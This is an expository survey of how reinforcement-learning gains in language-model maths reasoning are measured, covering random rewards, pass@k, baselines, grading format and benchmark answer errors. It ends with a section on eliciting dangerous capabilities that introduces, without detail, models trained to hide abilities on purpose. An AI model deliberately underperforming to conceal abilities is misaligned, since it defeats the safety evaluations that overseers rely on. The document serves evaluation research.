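A large gain for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 is weak evidence that the model learned mathematics from a new reward, because a random reward can produce much of that gain. To show that the reward matters, researchers need to compare it with a random one, using a good prompt, and test it on other models and newer problems.

One model's failure to improve from random rewards in one experiment doesn't show that its whole family can't. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) reported that random rewards raised the accuracy of an OLMo-2 checkpoint from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The training questions were random tokens, accompanied by an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and give the final answer in a set format. Without the instruction, the result was sharply different. The questions couldn't have taught the model mathematics,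 so the training must have drawn out an ability it already had. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The effect of inaccurate rewards also depends on the model and the training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions. With accurate rewards, it reached 75.9%. It learned nothing when half were reversed, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. The 4.8% starting score is another reason to be careful about baselines, since Wu and colleagues measured 67.6% for Qwen2.5-7B without a template.

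Correct rewards still beat random ones on MATH-500, AIME 2025 and the new arithmetic problems. The results with random rewards also don't show that the gains of reasoning models are an illusion. R1-Zero also started from a base model, so some of its early gain may have come from learning the format, but its 62-point gain on AIME 2024 is far larger than any that random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B on that exam.

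## Base models given many attempts: what reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning (RL) with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21 points. Random rewards can't teach a model mathematics, so some of the gains from RL must come from abilities the model already had. Researchers disagree about whether RL with accurate rewards teaches a model new mathematics or only makes it produce reliably what it could already produce occasionally. DeepSeekMath's developers had found that RL left pass@k unchanged, but they tested only one model. From 2025, other groups investigated the question more widely by giving base models hundreds of attempts at each problem.

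### Estimating pass@k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^k. That is 28% for 16 attempts, 73% for 64 and 99% for 256.

Evaluators don't know the true chance p that a sample is correct, so they estimate pass@k from n samples, of which c are correct, as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. Each group is equivalent to k random attempts, so the estimate is unbiased, or right on average. Substituting c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k is simpler, but it gives estimates that are too low on average. With two correct samples out of ten and k = 5, the simpler method gives 67%, while the unbiased one gives 78%.

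On pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, a model can lead at k = 1 and trail at k = 256. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves each of them on 2% of attempts, while the RL model solves one on 60% of attempts and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the RL model's expected score is 30% and the base model's is 2%. With 256 attempts, the RL model's is 50% and the base model's is 99%.

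### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with RL-trained versions that other researchers had released. In most of the mathematical tests, the base models were Llama-3.1-8B and the 7B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5. Their RL-trained versions had been trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems and rewarded only for correct answers. The team used six benchmarks, including MATH-500, with 128 samples per problem, and AIME 2024, with 1,024. Each pair of models got the same prompt, without solved examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

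The RL models led with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On a set of science and mathematics questions from the Minerva paper, the 32B base model led by about nine points at k = 128. Tests on programming and on problems with images gave similar results.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, the olympiad-level set, and tested it at several points during training.

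| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH, training problems: pass@1 / pass@256 | Omni-MATH, test problems: pass@1 / pass@256 | MATH-500: pass@1 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 9.9% / 67.2% | 10.2% / 69.1% | 34.5% / 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 26.1% / 66.3% | 25.1% / 68.3% | 74.4% / 97.2% |
| 300 steps | 33.6% / 65.3% | 27.1% / 66.6% | 75.4% / 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 42.5% / 64.3% | 28.3% / 63.9% | 76.3% / 95.4% |

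On the training problems, pass@1 more than quadrupled while pass@256 fell by 2.9 points. On the 821 test problems from Omni-MATH, pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems.

MATH-500 is a poor test of the claim that RL narrows what a model can solve. The base model found a right answer to 96.2% of the problems, so RL had almost no room to add more, and the later changes were five problems or fewer. The team also tried five other RL algorithms, which all scored slightly above the base model at pass@256 on MATH-500.

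The 34.5% starting score is also low. Wu and colleagues got 67.6% from the same model without a chat template, so much of the rise at k = 1 may be due to a poor prompt for the base model. The prompt matters less at k = 256. Yue and colleagues noticed that base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers but produced readable and correct ones after enough attempts, so a large k removes most of the advantage that RL gains by teaching a format.

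On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL model solved 19, all of them among the 23. Perplexity is low when a model assigns a text high probability. In a check of only two problems, the base model's perplexity on the RL model's solutions matched the lower end of its perplexity on its own solutions, so the RL solutions resembled text that the base model was already likely to write.

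Yue and colleagues concluded that the RL models' reasoning was already present in the base models. They also tested distillation, using a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions. Unlike the RL models, it stayed well above its base model at every k, presumably because it had learned methods from a stronger model.

### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Guessing is also more likely to succeed when k is large. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. A model that can rule out most of the range would do better.

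To check whether correct answers came from valid reasoning, Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems that the model could apparently guess without reasoning. Of the hardest problems that remained, the base model had a valid solution for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the RL model for four of six. These samples are small, and the filter had already removed the AIME problems on which guessing matters most, but the base model still overtook the RL model on the filtered set.

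In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check far more solutions. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL-trained version. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as usual, but on CoT-Pass@K the RL model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The two models differed little on MATH-500, where the base model also soon found correctly reasoned solutions.

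The result depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. It may be more lenient towards reasoning that resembles its own, which would favour the RL model. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution, compared strict and lenient ways of combining the verdicts, and read some of the hardest cases themselves. They found that the base model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning.

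A reward for the final answer alone can improve reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's solutions are sound, and sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time while unsound ones do so 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.41, with a standard deviation of about 0.49. In a large group, GRPO then gives sound solutions an average advantage of +1.00 and unsound ones −0.43. Training therefore favours sound reasoning on average, although it also reinforces unsound solutions that happen to reach the right answer.

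### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

If RL mainly makes a model's likely solutions even likelier, a sampling method that does the same should raise scores without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested such a method. It aims to sample from the power distribution, in which the probability of a solution x is proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is its probability under the base model. The paper sets α to 4, so a solution twice as probable as another under the base model becomes 16 times as probable.

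Lowering the temperature also sharpens a model's output, but one token at a time, without accounting for the solutions each token can lead to. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. Opening A leads to one complete solution, which has a probability of 44%, and opening B leads to two, which have a probability of 28% each. Ordinary sampling chooses A 44% of the time. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling squares the probabilities of the openings (44% and 56%), which lowers A's share to 38%. The power distribution squares the probabilities of the three complete solutions, which raises A's share to 55%.

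Nobody can calculate the power distribution directly, because that would require adding up p(x)^α over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method in statistics:

1. The model extends the solution by 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/4.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there on.
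3. The program replaces the old version x with the new version x′ with probability min(1, [p(x′)^α × q(x|x′)] / [p(x)^α × q(x′|x)]).
4. After ten attempted rewrites, the program returns to step 1 and adds another 192 tokens.

Here q(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. Including it corrects for the model proposing some rewrites more often than others. The method uses no answer key or reward model, but on MATH-500 it generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

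| MATH-500 | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 1/4 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 25.2 points, compared with 28.9 for GRPO. Most of power sampling's gain came from the lower temperature, and the rewriting added only 5.8 points. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the same base model had scored 72.2% without a chat template. Power sampling beat GRPO on Phi, but GRPO had barely improved that model.

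With several attempts per problem, power sampling scored higher than GRPO on MATH-500, and with many attempts it matched the base model. It therefore raised the single-attempt score without the loss of variety that often accompanies RL.

The method may work because it selects probable solutions, a simpler explanation than the one Karan and Du proposed. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) reached this conclusion in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, where they found that such samplers don't reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. On Qwen2.5-7B, a faster power sampler scored 70.6% on MATH-500, and a plain search scored 70.0%. The search wrote 16 solutions in parallel and kept only the four most probable every 64 tokens. When the researchers trained the model to match the power distribution closely, its answers became far too short, because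 each extra token makes a text less probable.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) retested power sampling on newer models in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* and found a much smaller benefit. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 71.1% on MATH-500 with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, 73.5% with power sampling and 84.4% after RL. Power sampling thus recovered 18% of the gain from RL for this model, and between 19% and 27% for two others. It gave no consistent gain on AIME. Part of the difference from Karan and Du's results is probably due to the lower temperature used for ordinary sampling, which raised the starting score.

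### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

Zhang and colleagues then examined what RL had changed in Qwen3-4B. They ran the base and RL models side by side on 120 AIME problems. The base model generated each solution, but wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, the researchers used the RL model's token. This happened at about 4% of tokens.

| 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
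|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| RL model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The tokens borrowed from the RL model recovered about nine-tenths of the gain at k = 1. In one successful solution, the base model had added 404 and 405 when the RL model supplied the word "Wait". The base model then checked whether it had counted anything twice.

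Making the base model start with "Alright", as the RL model does, recovered about a third of the gain from RL. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut the base model's score from 10.0% to 4.5%. "Wait" helped only in the right places, and RL had taught the model something about where to put it. The base model could do almost all of the work once it had the right prompts from the RL model, but it seldom chose them itself.

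The combined system also solved more problems than the RL model at k = 256, so a system can benefit from the RL model's choices without losing as much variety. But it has to run both models for every token, so it is more a diagnostic tool than a practical method.

### Why ordinary RL misses the hardest problems

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of solutions that are all wrong. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, more than 99% of its groups of eight will be all wrong. According to *POPE* (2026), training on such problems stalls even with larger batches or longer runs, while the model keeps sharpening its output on easy ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) adds that updates on problems the model can already solve make its output less varied without helping it solve new ones.

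Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, overcame this obstacle by also training on a teacher's solutions. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on the teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then ran GRPO. Averaged over five models and three benchmarks, including MATH-500, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RL. Because the models also learned from a teacher, this is weaker evidence about RL itself. The result fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation can add new methods.

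### Problems that only the trained model solves

RL appears to add more in other experiments. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on an artificial set of rewriting rules, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. One rule, for example, replaces *dff* with *b*. The model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens, which is too few to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time.

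Before RL, the model solved none of the problems on the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it reliably solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge rules, for instance by replacing *bae* with *a* in one step instead of first turning *ae* into *c* and then *bc* into *a*. The team could check every step, and found that RL increasingly favoured valid shortcuts. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful solutions produced many more invalid shortcuts.

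They found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. However, the artificial problems were hard largely because of the token limit, and the original model might have solved more of them if it had had enough tokens to write out every step.

There are also examples from programming and mathematics:

- *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming puzzles that a model never solved before training. Ordinary GRPO made no progress. After a warm-up that gave partial credit for each test passed, RL raised pass@k by nearly 100 points.
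- *AuXSpec* (2026) reports on a model that writes formal descriptions of what programs should do. Within 256 attempts, the RL model solved 33 problems that its starting model missed, and the starting model solved one that the RL model missed.
- *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the training objective and kept pass@k above the base model's in most tests, even at very large k. The trained Qwen3-4B solved three AIME 2025 problems that neither the base model nor a GRPO-trained version solved.

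Longer training might also help. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL researchers suspected that earlier RL runs had ended before the models could really explore. ProRL's longer run produced new reasoning patterns, but the researchers acknowledged a loss on pass@k. In Yue and colleagues' 450-step run, pass@256 kept falling.

Some claims that RL adds new ability are based on too few attempts. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information, and on average the best of its two attempts beat the best of the base model's sixteen. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL applied directly to a partly trained base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, whereas RL after supervised fine-tuning only sharpened the model. On AIME, Zhang and colleagues' RL model was still more than eight points ahead at k = 64, but its lead disappeared by k = 256.

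A base model gives every possible text some probability, so no number of failures can prove that it lacks a solution. The dispute is partly about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can build new solutions by strengthening skills the model already has. If RL raises the success rate of each step in a ten-step solution from 50% to 90%, the success rate of the whole solution rises from about 0.1% to 35%. The model then regularly solves a problem it almost never solved before, using steps it could already perform some of the time.

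### Recognising the right answer

A base model's success at k = 256 is useful only if someone can tell which of the 256 answers is right. Yue and colleagues say they used pass@k to study the limits of a model's reasoning, not its practical value. Programmers can often run tests, and mathematicians can check a formal proof in Lean, so making many attempts can be practical there. A MATH or AIME problem has no such check unless the answer is already known.

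When Zhang and colleagues took a majority vote over 16 answers to each of the 120 AIME problems, the base model got 20 right (16.7%) and the RL model got 31. The base model's score with voting was lower than the 19.3% that the RL model averaged with a single attempt, even though the two models solved almost the same share of problems when given 256 attempts at each.

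## Published gains retested under a single protocol

In early 2025, many research groups reported that reinforcement learning (RL) had improved small reasoning models. Each group measured its gains with its own prompt, sampling settings and grading software. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) retested 23 trained models and their starting models under one protocol. Most RL models built on DeepSeek's distilled models showed little or no improvement. RL on base models had produced real gains, but they were often smaller than the gains Alibaba got by tuning the same base models to follow instructions.

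Some AIME 2024 scores fell sharply. The four models below all started from R1-Distill-1.5B, DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 28.7% in the retest.

| RL model | Score its developers reported | Score in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% |
| FastCuRL | 43.1% | 36.3% |
| II-Thought | 34.2% | 32.0% |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% |

Measured from 28.7%, Open-RS3's gain shrank from 18 points to one.

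### How far chance can move a score

If a model's true success rate is p and a test has n problems, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is roughly how far a measured score typically falls from the true rate. For a score of 80%, it is 1.8 points on the 500 problems of MATH-500 and 0.6 points on the full 5,000-problem test set. For a score of 50% on AIME's 30 problems, it is 9 points. A 95% margin of error is about twice as large, or about 18 points either way for that AIME score.

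The difference between two models' scores includes the error in both. At 80% on MATH-500, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points if the researcher compares only the totals. Comparing the answers problem by problem is more precise. If one model solves 30 problems that the other misses, and misses 15 that the other solves, its lead is 3 points, with a standard error of about √(30 + 15) = 6.7 problems, or 1.3 points. That lead is probably real, although the researcher could not tell from the totals alone.

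The formula includes chance variation from both the choice of test problems and the answers the model samples. A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in sampling, so repeating a test with different seeds measures only the variation from sampling. For R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME 2024, the formula gives 8.3 points, and the scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 4.8. The choice of problems accounts for about 6.7 points, since the squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total. Averaging ten runs reduces the 4.8 to 1.5 but leaves the 6.7 unchanged. Some of the variation from the choice of problems cancels out when two models are compared on the same problems.

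Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 seeds each. A single model's score varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 points on AMC 2023, which has 40 problems. Averages of five runs still varied a lot, but averages of 30 were much steadier. The researchers call 30 runs a minimum standard in one place and recommend at least ten in another. For the retest, they used ten runs on AIME and AMC and three on MATH-500.

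Repeated tests of a finished model also can't show how much its score depends on chance during training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three training runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in the random seed. The models averaged 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a wider spread than any change to the data or training recipe had produced. The weakest model left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, versus 10% and 3% for the others, so part of the spread may come from answer format.

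### Temperature, prompts and hardware

The developers of the retested models had used temperatures from 0 to 1, token limits from 3,000 to 32,768, and from 1 to 64 answers per problem. Changing only the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved them by up to 8. Top-p restricts sampling to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%. Lower temperatures made scores more repeatable but also lower, so Hochlehnert and colleagues chose the best settings for each model separately.

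The effect of temperature can be larger than the gain from training. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (October 2026), Jiang, Bao and colleagues tested R1-Distill-1.5B and several versions they had trained further. The models' averages over six mathematics tests were 12 to 18 points lower with greedy decoding (temperature 0) than with sampling at temperature 0.6. On 150 problems from MATH-500, the original model scored 83.1% with sampling and 67.2% with greedy decoding. About a fifth of its greedy solutions to the training problems ended in a loop of repeated text.

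The greedy runs also had a limit of 12,288 tokens, compared with 32,768 for the sampled runs, so some of the drop may come from solutions that needed more tokens. For trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had the same limit in both tests, the averages differed by at most 1.7 points.

The decoding method also changed the apparent benefit of RL. Training R1-Distill-1.5B on the full problem set raised its average by 3.0 points when Jiang and colleagues sampled the answers and by 7.4 points when they used greedy decoding.

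Hochlehnert and colleagues found that low token limits lowered accuracy by cutting solutions short. Long answers were also more often wrong, even when they ended well before the limit. Models tuned to follow instructions did best with their own chat template and a prompt written for mathematics. Their scores fell without a template, whereas the Qwen2.5-Math base model does better without one.

Larger models are sensitive to wording too. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, extra spaces and other changes that didn't affect the correct answer. On six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful change to individual words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. A single type of change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. The researchers ran each test only once, so chance explains some of these differences. They also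 limited GPT-5 to minimal reasoning.

Scores differed between computer clusters, including on MATH-500, even with the same model, seeds and settings. Different hardware can round numbers differently, and a tiny difference can change which token the model picks, which may then change all the text after it.

The choice of testing software usually mattered less. In one comparison on AIME 2024, R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% with both programs, while s1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other, a difference of only four answers out of 90.

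### The RL gains that survived

The table shows selected retest results for single attempts. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, here on solutions written by a stronger model.

| Model | Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | starting model | 84.9% | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS3 | RL | 84.2% | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| FastCuRL | RL | 87.9% | 36.3% | 27.0% |
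| DeepScaleR | RL | 87.8% | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | base model | 64.3% | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| LIMR | RL | 76.5% | 30.7% | 7.8% |
| Oat-Zero-7B | RL | 79.4% | 28.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Alibaba's tuning | 82.9% | 15.7% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | base model | 64.6% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B | RL | 77.9% | 14.0% | 4.3% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | RL | 83.9% | 19.7% | 15.7% |
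| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Alibaba's tuning | 77.1% | 12.3% | 7.3% |
| s1.1-7B | SFT | 80.8% | 19.0% | 21.0% |
| OpenThinker-7B | SFT | 88.3% | 30.5% | 26.0% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | SFT | 81.6% | 53.0% | 41.0% |

Hochlehnert and colleagues count only DeepScaleR as a robust improvement among the nine RL models that started from R1-Distill-1.5B. Its developers reported an AIME 2024 score six points above its retested score, but it still gained about eight points over R1-Distill-1.5B on both the 2024 and 2025 exams. Two of the nine models were trained mainly to give shorter answers, so it is unsurprising that they didn't improve.

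Hochlehnert and colleagues are probably too harsh on FastCuRL. Its gain fell from 7.6 points on AIME 2024 to 4.7 on AIME 2025, which they take as a sign of overfitting. But the standard error of the smaller gain is only about two points, given the variation between seeds. They also point out that the new methods' gains lie within the range of R1-Distill-1.5B's scores across seeds and sampling settings. This shows that a lucky run or a better setting could look like a gain, but not that two averages over ten runs are the same.

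RL on 7-billion-parameter base models raised MATH-500 scores by 12 to 19 points. LIMR and Oat-Zero also improved on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues again suspect overfitting, but these models and their base model each solved fewer than three of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, too few for a precise comparison.

Alibaba's instruction-tuned model beat every RL version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, SimpleRL-Zoo roughly matched the instruction-tuned model, and Open-Reasoner-Zero beat it by 6.8 points. The paper's text says that Open-Reasoner-Zero won on all six tests, but the table shows it behind on the science and mathematics questions from the Minerva paper, at 31.6% against 34.9%.

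### Supervised fine-tuning

Gains from supervised fine-tuning held up better on the newer exam, AIME 2025. OpenThinker beat its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by 18 points on AIME 2024 and 19 on AIME 2025. OpenThinker2 scored far higher than OpenThinker on AIME but 6.7 points lower on MATH-500.

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning is the more mature method. Their comparison shows that it worked well for these models, but not that it is better than RL when both learn from the same information. s1.1 and OpenThinker learned from full solutions by R1, itself a product of RL, while the RL models had little to learn from except whether their own answers were right. The paper also classifies Eurus2 Prime inconsistently, listing it under RL in one table and under supervised fine-tuning in another.

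The gains from RL and distillation differed more when models had several attempts at a problem. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR, which was trained with RL, led its starting model by 9.0 points with one attempt but by only 0.2 with ten. For s1.1, which was trained by distillation, the lead grew from 5.7 points to 13.5. Hochlehnert and colleagues see no consistent loss of variety from RL, because RL models seldom scored below their starting models with five or ten attempts. But Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake RL models after tens or hundreds of attempts, and ten attempts are too few to test this. DeepScaleR's shrinking lead fits their finding, and s1.1's growing lead fits their other result, that distillation can add new methods.

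### Understated baselines

In May 2025, Chandak and colleagues compared the starting scores in seven widely shared RL papers with Alibaba's published scores or those from the *Sober Look* retest. The seven included a paper on training with one example, three papers that rewarded a model's own confidence, and *Spurious Rewards*. Most had understated the starting score. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one had scored elsewhere. Chandak and colleagues suggested remedies including clearer answer formats, better parsing, recommended temperatures and few-shot examples.

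Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 in *Spurious Rewards* and 64.3% in the retest. With the higher score as the baseline, the gain from rewarding correct answers falls from 29.1 points to 14.2, and the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 to 6.5.

This subtraction mixes two protocols, as a reader pointed out in the comments on *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, the essay's version on the forum LessWrong. A better protocol might also have raised the trained model's score by 15 points, leaving the gain unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that testing every model the same way would be best, but as far as they knew, the teams had not released their trained models. They also cited two other papers that had measured the untrained model at 63.6% and 64.8%.

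*Sober Look* retested base models and RL models under the same protocol, which supplies part of the missing comparison. Three RL versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept gains of 12 to 15 points on MATH-500, in line with the corrected figure of 14.2. None had trained on random rewards, so the retest provides no similar support for the corrected random-reward figure of 6.5.

Low starting scores still appear in newer work. Jiang and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at 33.5% before training and 64.0% after RL on seven randomly chosen problems, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured the untrained model at 51.7%. The two teams tested on different problems from MATH-500, but seven training problems can hardly have taught the model much mathematics. It probably learned mostly how to work with the prompt and stay within a limit of 2,688 tokens.

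### Finding and comparing answers

The original MATH grader mostly compared strings of characters. Lewkowycz and colleagues added a comparison using SymPy, a symbolic algebra program that can recognize equal expressions written in different ways. This raised the 62-billion-parameter Minerva's score from 26.5% to 27.6%, about 55 more of the 5,000 problems, without any change to the model.

Epoch AI runs three graders on the level 5 problems in MATH. One compares strings after standardizing their notation, and another uses SymPy, so it accepts 2.5 for 5/2. The third uses a language model to judge whether the answers match, and Epoch AI uses its results for most of its charts. But the model being tested gets no points for a correct solution if it doesn't write "ANSWER:" before its final answer.

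Training can teach a model to put its answers where the grading program reads them. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured this effect in October by grading the same outputs twice. On a question about a runner's average speed, Qwen2.5-7B ended its solution with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while its RL version wrote B in a `\boxed{}` command. A program that reads only the box marks the first answer wrong and the second right.

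On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, programs that read only the box showed a gain of 30.6 points from RL. Lyu's own program, which also accepts answers stated in the text, showed a gain of 9.8. The share of the gain due to format is therefore

(30.6 − 9.8) / 30.6 = 68%

Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so format accounted for 82% of the original gain. When language models instead of Lyu's program read a sample of the responses, the figure was 77%.

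The 82% applies to outputs that Lyu generated and graded, not to the gains that the models' developers published. Nearly all of it comes from grading programs that check for a boxed answer first. An Alibaba program that also searches the text for answer letters measured a gain of only 1.0 point on the same ARC-Challenge outputs. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different recipe, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain. That model's base version already boxed nearly every answer when asked.

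Lyu found almost no gain from formatting on MATH-500 and GSM8K with programs that read the last boxed answer. Both the base and RL models boxed 96% to 97% of the answers that Lyu's program could read. Formatting can still matter on MATH with another prompt, as it did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Spurious Rewards*.

### Errors in FrontierMath's answers

A grader can extract a model's answer accurately and still score it incorrectly if the reference answer is wrong. On FrontierMath, a model submits its answer as a short Python function, so the grader doesn't have to search for it in the text. Yet Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that an audit completed in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

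All models scored higher on the corrected version, and their ranking stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The errors had therefore made models look weaker than they were, but had affected comparisons between them less.

Earlier checks had missed most of the errors. When Epoch AI had a random sample of problems reviewed a second time, about one in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a later AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

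The low error estimates had also affected a conclusion about what models could do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that models had already solved 57% of the problems. It assumed that 10% of all problems had errors, which it considered a cautious figure, and concluded that another 20% were probably out of reach. But 42% of the problems had errors, so faulty answers could account for most of the problems that no model had solved.

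## Why a capability claim should state its elicitation method

A MATH score depends on both the model and the method used to produce its answers. The largest Minerva model scored 33.6% with one solution per problem and 50.3% with a majority vote over 64 solutions, using the same weights. If a report omits the method, readers may underrate the model from the lower score or not realise how much computation the higher one took.

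Much newer results have the same ambiguity. In First Proof's October 2026 round, a harness built on GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten problems, while the model alone solved seven. The claim "GPT-6 Astra solves nine out of ten" would mislead anyone who planned to spend $36 on the model alone.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

The elicitation method matters most when testers want to show that a model can't do something dangerous, such as help an attacker break into computer systems. A failure shows only that one method didn't draw the ability out, whereas a success is strong evidence that the model has the ability, unless the model had seen the test or the grader made a mistake.

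Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, made this argument in *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024). New prompting techniques kept raising scores, so testers could not easily tell whether a better technique would overturn a negative result. For example, Google's Gemini Ultra had beaten GPT-4 on the multiple-choice test MMLU with a new way of combining its answers, but GPT-4 was ahead when both models used an ordinary majority vote over 32 chains of thought. Days later, Microsoft narrowly beat Gemini Ultra's record with another prompting technique.

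Many AI companies have responsible scaling policies, which tie a model's safeguards to its measured abilities. Suppose a company had promised extra safeguards for any model that reached 70% on MATH. GPT-4 Code Interpreter scored 69.7% with one answer per problem, just below the threshold. An instruction to verify the answer with code, which any user could have added to the prompt in a few sentences, raised the score to 73.5%. A weighted vote over 16 solutions raised it further to 84.3%.

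A model that fails repeatedly may also still succeed on rare occasions. If a model succeeds on a share p of attempts, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 100 failures the true success rate could still be about 3%. Even at 1%, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can often see at once whether an attempt worked, and in those cases pass@k is the right measure. On MATH, pass@k overstates what a user can get.

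### Models with deliberately hidden abilities

With an ordinary model, testers don't know which abilities they have missed. Researchers have therefore trained models to hide a known ability and then tried to recover it.

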